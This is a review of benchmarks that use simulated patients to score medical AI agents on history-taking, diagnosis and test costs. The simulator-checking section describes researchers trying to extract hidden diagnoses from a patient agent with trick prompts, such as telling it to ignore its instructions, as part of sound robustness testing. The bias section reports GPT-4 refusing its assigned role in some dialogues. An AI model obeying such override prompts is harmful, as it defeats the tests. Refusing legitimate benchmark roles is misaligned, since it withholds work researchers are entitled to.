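None of these systems tests the skill of examining a patient. An agent that asks to listen to the woman's chest reads "crackles over the lower right lung", whereas a doctor has to hear them. MedConsultBench has no physical examination, which its designers list as a limitation. AgentClinic's journal cases do require agents to interpret images. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 37.2% of these cases correctly when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to ask for it, so interpreting the cases was a much bigger problem than remembering to request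 the image.

### Ending the conversation

Each MedConsultBench case has four stages. The agent takes a history, asking one question per turn for up to 20 turns. It then gives a ranked differential diagnosis with its reasons, followed by a complete treatment plan. In the last stage, the patient raises a new difficulty, such as the cost of a medicine, and the agent has to revise the plan.

AgentClinic also allows 20 turns. GPT-4's accuracy was 25% with a limit of 10 turns, 38% with 15 and 52% with 20. Some of the loss at the lower limits came from conversations in which the agent ran out of turns before naming a diagnosis. Accuracy fell to 48% with 25 turns and 43% with 30, possibly because the 2023 version of GPT-4 struggled with long transcripts.

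Newer models seem to have less trouble with long runs. In MedSP1000, which has no turn limit, most models earned a larger share of the marking points in longer runs. The exception was Baichuan-M3, a medical model that can process only about 41,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, roughly the length of the longest cases. Longer runs may score higher because a thorough agent asks more questions, so this doesn't show that extra turns would help a hasty agent.

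A simulation without a turn limit also tests when the agent decides to stop. In one experiment, five copies of GPT-5.5 played different specialists treating a two-year-old with an altered mental state. At the seventh turn they voted three to two that the child was stable, which ended the case before anyone had given fluids or checked blood sugar.

AutoMedic is unusual in that the agent sees the exam question and its answer options only after interviewing the patient for up to 20 turns. During the interview, it doesn't know whether it will have to name a disease, choose a drug or pick the next test.

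### What models scored

On AgentClinic's exam-based cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 62.1% correctly, GPT-4 51.6%, GPT-4o 34.2% and Llama 2 70B 4.5%. Three physicians averaged 54%, but the margin of 28.5 points either way is too wide for a useful comparison with the models. Cases from hospital records were harder, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 42.9%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better.

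Schmidgall and colleagues found that a model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its AgentClinic score. But AgentClinic also removes the answer options, and that change alone lowered scores in CRAFT-MD. In a sample of cases, GPT-4 collected 67% of the relevant facts on average, 72% in the cases it got right and 63% in those it got wrong. Missing facts probably explain some of the errors, but the gap is too small to suggest they explain most.

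AutoMedic keeps the answer options, which makes it a cleaner test of how much interviewing lowers scores. Oh and colleagues ran models from 2025 and earlier on six question sets, and every model scored lower in conversation than on the original questions. The gap was smallest for strong general models such as Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the loss had little to do with medicine. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended conversations inappropriately, and Med42, a medical model, answered its own questions without waiting for the patient.

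Scores on the static questions and in conversation were fairly closely related (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be perfect). The answer options probably account for much of the difference between this result and AgentClinic's. Pooling easy and hard question sets would also raise the correlation, because a hard set lowers both scores.

MedSP1000 has the newest models of the three, and its score is the percentage of the educators' marking points that an agent meets.

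| Model | Release date | Marking points met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 54.7% |
| Qwen-3.5 | March 2026 | 51.5% |
| Baichuan-M3 (medical) | January 2026 | 40.0% |
| MedGemma (medical) | July 2025 | 39.5% |

The two medical models came last by more than 11 points. Liang and colleagues suggest that their developers tuned them too narrowly for single exam-style questions. Baichuan-M3's short memory may also have lowered its score in long cases. GPT-5.5 gained less than one point from more computation. On 100 cases that clinicians had corrected, it scored 67.1% in a single run, 67.8% when the researchers combined five runs by majority vote and 68.0% as a team of five simulated specialists.

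GPT-5.5 lost marks for small slips as well as larger omissions. In a stroke case, it ordered the right tests and made the right decision about clot-dissolving treatment, but it started a blood-pressure drug at 20 mg instead of 10 mg and didn't record a discussion of the risks. In a case about diet in pregnancy, it took a detailed history of what the woman ate, but never told her how much fish the guidelines recommend and left her last two questions unanswered. GPT-5.5 also powered the Codex agent that prepared the cases, which could conceivably give it a small advantage, although the wording comes from the educators.

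### Checking the simulator

A poor simulated patient can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Ferber and colleagues ran the most thorough checks, testing whether MIRA's patient agent gave stable answers, stuck to the notes and avoided revealing the diagnosis.

To test stability, the researchers took questions from four points in each sampled conversation and had an LLM reword them. A fresh copy of the patient agent, given the same conversation up to that point, answered each reworded question. A physician compared 622 pairs of answers and judged 99.4% of them consistent. About 99% of the answers also matched the notes, and a separate LLM judge reached similar figures.

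MIRA and two groups of physicians each interviewed the same 311 patients, producing 933 conversations. A physician read them all to check for leakage and found none in which the patient gave away the diagnosis too early. The researchers then tried to force a leak with 11 kinds of trick prompt in each of 80 cases, and all 880 attempts failed. For example, they told the patient agent to ignore its instructions, pretended to be the head of department, and asked for the answer as a poem.

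These zeros depend on what counts as a leak. Patients sometimes disclosed the results of earlier tests, which Ferber and colleagues counted separately because a real patient could mention them too. This happened in 31 of the 933 conversations (3.3%) and in 119 of the 880 trick prompts (13.5%), most often in pancreatic cancer cases. Hearing about an earlier biopsy makes the diagnosis much easier, but the agent and the physicians could look up the same results in those cases, so the comparison between them remains fair.

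The checks on the other systems are lighter. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of MedSP1000's 1,638 cases and gave them an average of 4.78 out of 5. They also reviewed 100 completed runs, and 97.7% of their ratings for qualities such as staying in role were 4 or 5. They corrected the errors they found, but nobody did the same for the other 1,538 cases.

Three clinicians rated 20 AgentClinic dialogues for realism. They gave the patients an average of 6.7 out of 10 and complained that the patients talked too much and repeated questions. All three clinicians co-wrote the paper, so an independent panel might have given lower scores.

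### Patients who forget, worry or mistrust the doctor

A simulated patient can pass all these checks and still be unrealistic if the notes it follows are incomplete. If the doctor who saw the woman with the cough never wrote down her kidney disease, MIRA's patient agent would say that it doesn't know whether she has any, even though the real woman would know. A medical agent that asks a better question than the original doctor did therefore gets no credit for it.

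Most simulated patients are also unusually helpful. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that distress, mistaken beliefs or a poor understanding of health can make real patients unreliable, and that their simulator doesn't fully model this. Ferber and colleagues concede something similar about patients who hesitate, leave things out or contradict themselves. They argue that neither MIRA nor the physicians had an advantage, because both interviewed the same simulated patients. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but both might do worse with real patients.

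Ferber and colleagues also tried six altered versions of their patients, each on 80 cases. In five versions, the patients were very anxious, were convinced that they had cancer, were convinced that they were healthy, spoke only German, or spoke only French. In the sixth, the researchers changed the patient's sex. MIRA's accuracy fell by 1.2 points with anxious patients and by 10 points when the sex was changed. Neither change was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the researchers conclude that performance was stable. Eighty cases are too few to support that conclusion. The plausible range for anxious patients runs from a 7.5-point loss to a 5-point gain, and the 10-point loss should be tested on more cases before anyone dismisses it.

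AgentClinic includes 23 biases for the patient or the doctor, one of which makes the patient distrust the doctor because of the doctor's sexual orientation. GPT-4's accuracy fell only slightly, from 52% to 51.3%, when patients had social prejudices of this kind. It fell to 48% when they made errors of reasoning, such as being sure of a diagnosis they had found online. Mixtral was more sensitive to biased patients, dropping from 37% to about 33%.

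GPT-4's small losses may partly reflect a failure to play the role it was given. In the gender bias tests, it openly refused to follow the instruction in 25 of 215 dialogues. The instructions also change the patient's attitude more than the facts of her case. A suspicious patient may say less, but the case record behind her is still correct, so these tests can't show whether an agent would notice that a patient is wrong about her own medicines.

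## How history-taking is scored

To score a medical agent's history-taking as an OSCE examiner would, researchers need a checklist for each case and a program that recognises when a question draws out an item on it. Qiao and colleagues have the most detailed scheme, which uses the single facts that MedConsultBench divides each case into.

### Turning an interview into a count

The checklist for a diagnosis, called its minimum necessary information, lists the facts an agent should obtain before making that diagnosis. To build each list, Qiao and colleagues find facts that often accompany the diagnosis in past consultations and have an LLM extract the essential findings from guidelines and textbooks. Clinicians then cut and merge the results to at most 12 facts. If a patient has two diagnoses, the two lists are combined.

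Clinicians don't fully agree on which facts are necessary. When they judged 1,847 candidate facts, their agreement was 0.78, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed, for example, on whether a smoking history is essential for diagnosing pneumonia or merely helpful. The team treated such items as essential if a guideline explicitly listed them.

During the interview, software compares each question and answer with the facts in the case. It looks first for matching words and synonyms, then passes unclear matches to a small LLM and discards those with an LLM confidence below 75%. An agent can therefore lose credit for a fact it obtained if the wording was unusual. The software records which facts the agent had at each turn.

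### The five measures

In the formulas, G is the set of facts the agent has obtained when it gives its diagnosis, N is the set of needed facts, and T is the turn at which it gives the diagnosis. Vertical bars mean the number of facts in a set, and G ∩ N is the set of facts in both G and N. The 20 in the first formula is MedConsultBench's turn limit.

> Coverage = (|G ∩ N| / |N|) × (20 / T)

The history-taking score combines the share of needed facts that the agent obtained with a speed bonus, which doubles the score of an agent that finishes in 10 turns.

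> Redundancy = (weight of facts in G but not in N) / (weight of facts in N)

Redundancy measures how much the agent collected beyond the list, so lower is better. Red flags (warning signs such as chest pain) have a weight of 3, facts that help define the condition 2, and minor supporting facts 1. Oddly, checking for an unlisted red flag therefore counts three times as much against an agent as asking about an unlisted minor symptom.

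> Information gain per turn = (1 / T) × sum over turns of max(0, H before the turn − H after it)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities of the diagnoses are. It is zero when one diagnosis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The formula is H = −Σ p(d) log p(d), where p(d) is the probability of diagnosis d. DistilBERT, a small language model, reads the conversation after each turn and estimates these probabilities. If pneumonia and bronchitis each have a probability of 50%, entropy is 1 bit. If the next answer raises pneumonia to 90% and lowers bronchitis to 10%, entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the question's information gain is 0.53 bits.

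A question that increases doubt scores zero, so agents don't lose marks for exploring, but it still uses a turn, which lowers the average. In StatPearls' chemotherapy example, the most important question in the interview would lengthen the list of possible infections, so it would probably score zero.

> Agreement with the doctor's next question = matching turns / turns scored

To find out what a doctor would ask next, Qiao and colleagues turned each real consultation into a sequence of question types, using the simulator's templates, and estimated how likely each type is to follow the ones before it. A question is acceptable if its type is among the most likely to come next and clinicians approved that type. The score is the share of turns on which the agent asks an acceptable question.

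> Order violations = |V| / |P|

P is the set of order rules, and V is the set of rules that the agent broke. Each rule covers two types of question that doctors asked in the same order in at least 80% of the consultations that included both. Suppose doctors nearly always ask how long a cough has lasted before they ask about family illnesses. An agent breaks this rule if it asks about family illnesses first, or if it asks about them without ever asking how long the cough has lasted. It doesn't break the rule if it asks neither question.

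By that definition, an agent that refuses to ask questions should get 0, the best possible score. But in a validity check by Qiao and colleagues, such an agent got 1.00, the worst. The scoring program evidently handles refusals differently from the published formula.

### A fast agent and a thorough one

Suppose the list of needed facts for the 67-year-old woman with the cough has eight items, including her warfarin use and her kidney disease. Agent A obtains six of them in 10 turns, Agent B obtains all eight in 20 turns, and both diagnose pneumonia.

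| | Needed facts obtained | Turns | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 6 of 8 | 10 | 6/8 × 20/10 = 1.5 |
| Agent B | 8 of 8 | 20 | 8/8 × 20/20 = 1.0 |

Agent A scores higher, although the two facts it missed, the patient's warfarin use and kidney function, both matter when prescribing an antibiotic. An agent that asked one useful question and then diagnosed immediately would score even higher, at 1/8 × 20/1 = 2.5.

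The paper's explanation of the score doesn't match its formula. Qiao and colleagues describe 1.0 as full coverage at turn 1, but the formula gives 20 in that case. An agent with full coverage scores 1.0 only if it uses all 20 turns. The doctors' baseline of 1.785 would be impossible if 1.0 were the maximum, so they presumably calculated the results with the formula as printed.

They also calculate a secondary measure of delay that penalizes omissions more heavily. It divides the turn at which each key fact appeared by the turn of diagnosis, and treats a fact that never appeared as appearing at turn 20. If the warfarin and the kidney disease are key facts, each would give agent A a delay of 20/10 = 2, twice the worst possible delay for a fact that agent B obtained. This measure isn't part of the main ranking.

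Including those two facts in the example's list is generous, because Qiao and colleagues define needed facts as evidence for or against a diagnosis, and neither warfarin nor weak kidneys does much to confirm or exclude pneumonia. If the list had only the other six facts, with a total weight of 12, agent A would score 2.0 for coverage and agent B would still score 1.0. If the two extra facts had a weight of 2 each, agent B would also have a redundancy of 4/12 = 0.33. It would then do worse on both measures because it asked the questions needed to prescribe safely.

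### What 19 models scored

Qiao and colleagues tested 19 models, the newest from November 2025, and scored real online consultations on the same measures as a baseline. These are the doctors' results and those of five of the models:

| | Coverage (higher is better) | Redundancy (lower) | Information gain per turn (higher) | Agreement with next question (higher) | Order violations (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
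| Doctors' baseline | 1.785 | 0.033 | 0.283 | 58.5% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.036 | 52% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.038 | 55% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.035 | 51% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 1.19 | 0.025 | 37% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 1.55 | 0.015 | 25% | 35% |

The best models scored about 0.8 on coverage, less than half the doctors' score. They didn't necessarily gather less than half as many of the needed facts, because the score also depends on the number of turns. A model could score 0.8 by gathering 80% of the facts in 20 turns or 40% in 10, and the results tables don't show which happened.

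The same is true of the doctors' score. The consultations average 13.1 messages, so if doctors wrote about half of them, they typically reached a diagnosis after six or seven of their own messages. At that speed, their score of 1.785 corresponds to only about 58% of the needed facts. By this rough estimate, the best models may have collected more of the needed facts than the doctors and scored lower because they took longer.

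Speed alone can't explain the doctors' lead on information gain. At Gemini 3 Pro's rate, a full 20 turns would yield a total of 0.76, which the doctors would reach in under three turns. The doctors also collected almost nothing outside the needed lists, partly because the lists draw on facts that recur in consultations of the same kind.

Qiao and colleagues conclude that the top models have distinct clinical styles. The history-taking scores offer little support for this, because all five measures rank the 19 models in almost the same order.

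### Coverage without the speed bonus

*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) scores history-taking by the share of a case's relevant facts that the agent gathers, without considering speed. This Information Coverage Rate is |G ∩ E| / |E|, where G is the set of facts the agent gathers and E is the set of relevant facts. E includes examination findings and test results, which the agent has to request, and averages about 10 facts for skin cases and 43 for hospital records. The paper's benchmark, EviMed, has 1,000 cases from five sources and allows 16 turns.

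The table shows each model's average over the five sources. The last column shows the share of cases the model diagnosed correctly when it received the whole case at the start.

| Model | Facts obtained | Correct diagnosis after interview | Correct diagnosis from full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.9% | 56.8% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.1% | 46.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8% | 40.7% | 74.9% |
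| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 26.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% | 22.3% | 36.5% |

GPT-5 made the most correct diagnoses but obtained fewer facts than two small models that were wrong about three-quarters of the time. A strong model can often infer a diagnosis from an incomplete history. On the exam-based cases, GPT-5 diagnosed 78% correctly with 31% of the facts. Coverage, the share of facts a model obtains, is therefore a poor guide to which of two models will diagnose better. It is more informative within a single benchmark and set of models. On the two hardest sets of cases, Long and colleagues found that interviews ending in a correct diagnosis had higher coverage than those that did not.

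REFINE, a method that can use different models for questioning and reasoning, has a checker that looks for gaps in the evidence behind a proposed diagnosis and sends the interviewer back to fill them. GPT-5-mini in all the roles diagnosed 51.5% of cases correctly. Accuracy rose to 58.2% when the smaller Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini did the rest, and fell to 27.1% when GPT-5-mini asked the questions and Qwen2.5-7B did the rest. A single end-to-end score would not separate how well an agent asks questions from how well it does the other tasks.

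*The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates interviewing from diagnosis in another way. In its benchmark, MAQuE, each model interviews the patient for up to 10 rounds, and then GPT-5 makes the diagnosis from every model's conversation, so differences in accuracy come from the interviews. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when given only the patient's opening complaint, 69.2% when given the interviews by GPT-4o, the best interviewer, and 85.2% when given the full case.

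MAQuE reports coverage and the number of questions separately, so the effect of a speed bonus can be calculated. The fourth column below applies MedConsultBench's formula to MAQuE's averages, with a limit of 10 rounds.

| Interviewer | Questions asked | Facts obtained | Coverage with speed bonus | GPT-5's diagnosis correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.7 | 38.5% | 0.40 | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 37.4% | 0.39 | 69.2% |
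| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7 | 28.8% | 0.43 | 67.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.1 | 22.6% | 0.45 | 55.5% |

DeepSeek-V3 was among the worst interviewers by coverage and by the accuracy of the resulting diagnoses, but it ranks first when the speed bonus is included. The calculation uses averages rather than individual cases, so the numbers are approximate. The reversal is still a good reason to report coverage and interview length separately.

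Long interviews also have drawbacks, since patients get tired and stop answering. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tested models from 12 families, including Claude Opus 5, in simulated online consultations. Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions but also more misleading or potentially harmful statements. The researchers caution that the extra questions may not be the cause, because the same models also wrote longer replies, which may contain more medical claims.

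Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest coverage in MAQuE, at 38.5%, and Gong, Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that models diagnose from too little information. Part of the shortfall comes from the test. The simulated patient gives at most three facts per answer, so 10 rounds reveal at most 30, but the cases taken from MedQA average 36. The facts also include details such as a patient's ethnicity or job, whether or not they matter to the diagnosis. GPT-4o mini decided which facts each interview had covered. Human annotators checked its scores for qualities such as clarity and empathy, but not for coverage.

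Coverage also depends on how forthcoming the patient is. GPT-4o mini obtained 51.3% of the facts when it interviewed a straightforward patient and 39.5% when the patient was vague, emotional and limited to three facts at a time. Coverage figures from different benchmarks are therefore not comparable.

Some facts may be impossible to obtain by asking. *MedDialBench* (2026), which tests models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, limits its 8 to 16 facts per case to things a patient could plausibly report. It also excludes 22 of 107 cases because none of the five models could diagnose them by interview. Its designers say these cases needed an examination or a scan, but the same filter would remove any case that all five models interviewed badly.

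A test can also score a history without a list of facts. *MedDDC-Eval* (2026) does this by measuring how well one fixed model can diagnose from the history, much as MAQuE uses GPT-5. Nobody has to decide in advance which facts are necessary, and an unusual line of questioning gets full credit if the model can diagnose from the answers. But the score depends on the model chosen, because a strong one can make up for an incomplete history. This method also gives no credit for asking the woman about her warfarin, since the model can recognise pneumonia without it.

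### Marking the history with a rubric

*MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses an LLM judge to score the agent's history-taking against written criteria. The patients come from a knowledge graph, a database that links diseases to their symptoms and drugs. An agent gets 0 if the information it collected is irrelevant, 1 if it collected some of the core information but not the features that distinguish the disease from similar ones, and 2 if its inquiry was structured and covered those features. *MedKGEval* converts these scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

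The rubric and MedConsultBench's formula score short interviews very differently. Under MedConsultBench's formula, an agent that stopped after one turn could outscore the doctors by finding a single needed fact. Under the rubric, DeepSeek-R1 gave its diagnosis after an average of 1.11 turns in English and had the lowest history score of eight models, 0.28. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest, 0.70. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.78 turns and came first with 0.69.

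The history score was a poor predictor of the diagnosis score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.45 for diagnosis in English and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.48, despite the large gap between their history scores. The simulated patients may explain some of this, because they volunteer one or two symptoms in each round, so an agent can learn a good deal without asking good questions.

The history score also depends heavily on how the patient behaves. Yu and colleagues use a second program to steer the patient, supplying details from the knowledge graph when the agent asks for them. Without this program, DeepSeek-R1's history score in Chinese fell from 68.9% to 33.4%. The judge also adds some error. Its marks for history-taking differed from those of human raters by 0.28 on average, compared with 0.48 and 0.51 for the two other models tested as judges.

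### Whether doctors' habits are the right standard

Qiao and colleagues argue for learning how to score histories from real consultations, mainly because there is no agreed standard for a good history. Doctors differ over what to ask and what to ask first, and having experts write rules for each case by hand is expensive and introduces their biases. The consultations show what doctors actually asked, clinicians can correct what is learned from them, and the same question types work for new cases.

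The researchers also checked that the coverage score separates real interviews from useless ones. On 50 cases, GPT-5.1 scored 0.81, compared with 0.32 for a fixed list of questions, 0.18 for random responses and 0 for refusing to help. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the score ranks two competent interviewers correctly.

Online doctors often take very short histories. In 2023, researchers had actors pose as patients on Chinese online platforms and compared the doctors' questions with clinical guidelines. According to Southern Medical University's *Anonymous Standardized Patient Visit Feedback Reports*, the doctors asked an average of 18.28% of the recommended questions, and 48% of the doctors got the diagnosis fully right. One actor played a woman with low mood 50 days after giving birth. Her doctor asked 5 of the 23 recommended questions, correctly suspected depression and advised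 her to see a psychiatrist or counsellor, but never asked whether she had thought of harming herself or her baby.

The guideline lists are long and include questions about housing and money, so 18% doesn't mean that the doctors missed four-fifths of what mattered. The platforms may also not be the ones MedConsultBench draws on. But face-to-face visits in rural China showed a similar pattern. In *The know-do gap in quality of health for chronic non-communicable diseases*, clinicians who saw actors playing patients with diabetes covered 17% of the recommended questions and examinations. About 80% of them diagnosed diabetes, but only 34% gave fully correct treatment. Short histories may often be enough to diagnose a common disease, which supports using short lists of needed facts, but they are weaker evidence of what a doctor should know before treating someone.

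This problem affects some of the five measures more than others. Coverage depends only partly on doctors' habits, because guidelines and clinicians also help shape the lists of needed facts. The order rules and the expected next question come almost entirely from what doctors did, and clinicians only refined the results. Doctors are bound to do well on the order rules, because a rule exists only if at least 80% of the relevant consultations followed it. But their own questions matched the expected next question only 58.5% of the time, so there must often be several reasonable things to ask. Gemini 3 Pro's 55% is close enough to suggest that this measure is of little use for comparing the best models with doctors.

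An agent could also lose marks for asking questions in a better order. Suppose it began by asking the woman with the cough what medicines she takes. It would learn about the warfarin at once, could ask why she takes it, and might consider heart failure or a clot in the lung earlier than a doctor who started with the cough. If online doctors usually ask about medicines late in the conversation, this agent would not match the expected question and would break several order rules.

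A little evidence suggests that following a doctor's usual routine doesn't help a model. Gong, Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to collect the information a doctor would typically consider, such as symptoms, medical history and examination results, before ending the interview. Its questions became more relevant, but the share of facts it obtained fell from 39.5% to 35.0%, and its diagnostic accuracy fell from 51.4% to 48.6%. The result comes from one small model from 2024, and the instruction listed topics without fixing their order, so it is only a hint that a stronger agent might do better choosing its own questions.

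## How diagnosis and test ordering are scored

After taking a history, an agent has to work out what could be wrong with the patient and which tests would settle the question. Many benchmarks score this stage by checking whether the final diagnosis matches the answer key. But a clinician at this point usually has a differential diagnosis, a list of possible conditions, and the score for a ranked list has to account for wrong entries and the position of the correct one.

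### Marking a list of possible diagnoses

The simplest score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the first k entries on the agent's list. Suppose an agent ranks a clot in the lung (a pulmonary embolism) as the most likely diagnosis for the 67-year-old woman with the cough, followed by pneumonia and heart failure. If the right diagnosis is second or third, the agent fails on top-1 accuracy and passes on top-3. The other entries don't affect the score, so an agent can improve its chances by filling all k places, however far-fetched the extra diagnoses are.

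In MedConsultBench, Qiao and colleagues score diagnoses with F1, a standard measure that balances the share of listed diagnoses that are right against the share of right diagnoses that are listed. Listing extra wrong diagnoses therefore lowers the score.

> F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct diagnoses on the agent's list, FP the number of incorrect ones on it, and FN the number of correct ones missing from it. If the answer key is pneumonia alone, an agent that lists only pneumonia has an F1 of 1, and an agent that lists pneumonia, pulmonary embolism and heart failure has an F1 of 2 / (2 + 2 + 0) = 0.5.

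A second measure looks at the order of the list. Each right diagnosis earns credit multiplied by 1/log2(rank + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0.29 for tenth. Qiao and colleagues add up the credit and divide it by the most that any list could earn on that case. These are the scores for four possible answers about the woman, with pneumonia as the key:

| Agent's list, in order | Top-1 | Top-3 | F1 | Ranking score |
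|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Right | Right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pneumonia, embolism, heart failure | Right | Right | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Embolism, pneumonia, heart failure | Wrong | Right | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Embolism | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

F1 gives the second agent half marks for a list that most doctors would consider sensible before the X-ray comes back. It also rewards agents for narrowing the list too early. Suppose the only candidates are pneumonia and an embolism. Listing both scores 0.67 whichever is right, while listing pneumonia alone scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it isn't. To maximize its average score, an agent should therefore drop the embolism as soon as it is more than two-thirds sure of pneumonia. The patient could still have nearly a one-in-three chance of having an embolism, which can be fatal.

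Qiao and colleagues calculate F1 on "core" diagnoses, which are the ones that most often go with the patient's complaint, plus rarer ones that are dangerous or that guidelines prioritise. Under the appendix's formula, any disease the agent lists outside the core set counts as an error, even if the patient has it. If the woman's answer key listed pneumonia as core and chronic kidney disease as non-core, an agent that correctly named both would score 0.67. A separate F1 covers non-core diagnoses but doesn't affect the main ranking of models.

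### What severity weights do

The ranking measure is the severity-weighted diagnostic score. Each diagnosis has a weight equal to its frequency among patients with the same opening complaint, multiplied by 0.9 if it is critical (such as a heart attack), 0.6 if it is major and 0.3 if it is minor. Because the score is a fraction of the best possible credit on the same case, the weight cancels out whenever the answer key has only one diagnosis, so missing a heart attack then lowers the score by the same amount as missing a seasonal allergy.

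When the answer key has several diagnoses, frequency can outweigh severity. Suppose the woman has both pneumonia and an embolism, and that 30% of patients with her complaint have pneumonia and 2% have an embolism. With pneumonia rated major and the embolism critical, the weights are 30 × 0.6 = 18 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The best possible credit is 18 + (1.8 × 0.63) = 19.1, so an agent that lists pneumonia but omits the embolism scores 18 / 19.1 = 0.94. The F1 score is lower, at 0.67, provided that clinicians have put the embolism in the core set.

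The two measures also compare models with doctors differently:

| | F1 on core diagnoses | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' baseline | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher than the doctors on F1 but well below them on ranking. The doctors' ranking score means that they put nearly all the important correct answers near the top, so most of their lost F1 probably comes from extra entries, which may include correct non-core diagnoses. Their lead on ranking is partly a result of how the metric is built, because its weights come from how often diagnoses occur in the same kind of consultation. Whether models seem to have caught up with doctors depends on which of the two scores a benchmark reports.

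### Sequential diagnosis in SDBench

Scoring only the final list of diagnoses doesn't measure how the agent reached it. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft benchmark in which the agent must work toward a diagnosis and is charged for doing so. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, published between 2017 and 2025. The conferences are teaching articles in which hospital doctors reason through a difficult case.

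The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, low blood oxygen and shadows on his lung scans. At each turn the agent can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once.

An LLM called the gatekeeper holds the whole case file, including the diagnosis, and releases findings on request. It gives the result of a named test but refuses vague requests such as "blood work", and it doesn't interpret results. At first it answered "not available" when the case file didn't mention a test, as several other simulators do. Nori and colleagues found that this revealed which lines of inquiry were unproductive, so the gatekeeper now invents a plausible result without marking it as invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, real and invented, and flagged eight as possible problems,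 but decided after discussion that none of the eight had leaked the diagnosis. The invented results could still be biased in subtler ways, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes them up.

Another LLM, OpenAI's o3, scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counts as correct. A 4 means that the agent identified the right disease but made a small omission that would leave treatment largely unchanged. An answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the right one gets a 3 and fails, so SDBench, like F1, discourages hedging. Physicians who checked 112 diagnoses disagreed with o3 on five and thought it had been too strict on four of those. This is reassuring because o3 also powered the best diagnostic agent and might have favoured its own answers.

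### Putting a price on each test

SDBench adds up what the investigation would cost. Each visit to the doctor costs $300, and test prices come from a 2023 list published by a large US health system. Software matches more than 98% of the tests the agent requests to standard billing codes, and an LLM estimates the prices of the rest.

A visit covers any number of consecutive questions and ends when the agent orders a test. An agent that asks the woman about her cough, her medicines and her kidneys and then orders an X-ray pays $300 plus the cost of the X-ray. If it asks about the cough, orders the X-ray and then asks about her medicines, it pays $600 plus the cost of the X-ray. The rule favours a thorough history at the start, but it also charges the agent for returning to the patient with a new idea, which the National Academies' committee treats as a normal part of diagnosis.

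Nobody has to decide how many dollars a correct diagnosis is worth, because Nori and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and look for systems that no other system beats on both. These are the figures from the 2025 preprint:

| | Correct diagnoses | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO, lower-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
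| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. The second picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors. The panel then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis.

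With o3 as the underlying model and no budget limit, the panel cut the cost of tests by 40%, but its three-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Going from the lower-cost setting to the combined panels raises accuracy by 5.6 points and adds $4,788 per case, or about $85,000 for each extra correct diagnosis.

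The peer-reviewed version came out in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal cases correctly, and that a cost-optimised version reached 81% at less than half the estimated cost of comparison systems. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the system's investigations cost less than the doctors'. All these costs are estimates from a price list, and no hospital has achieved the savings in practice.

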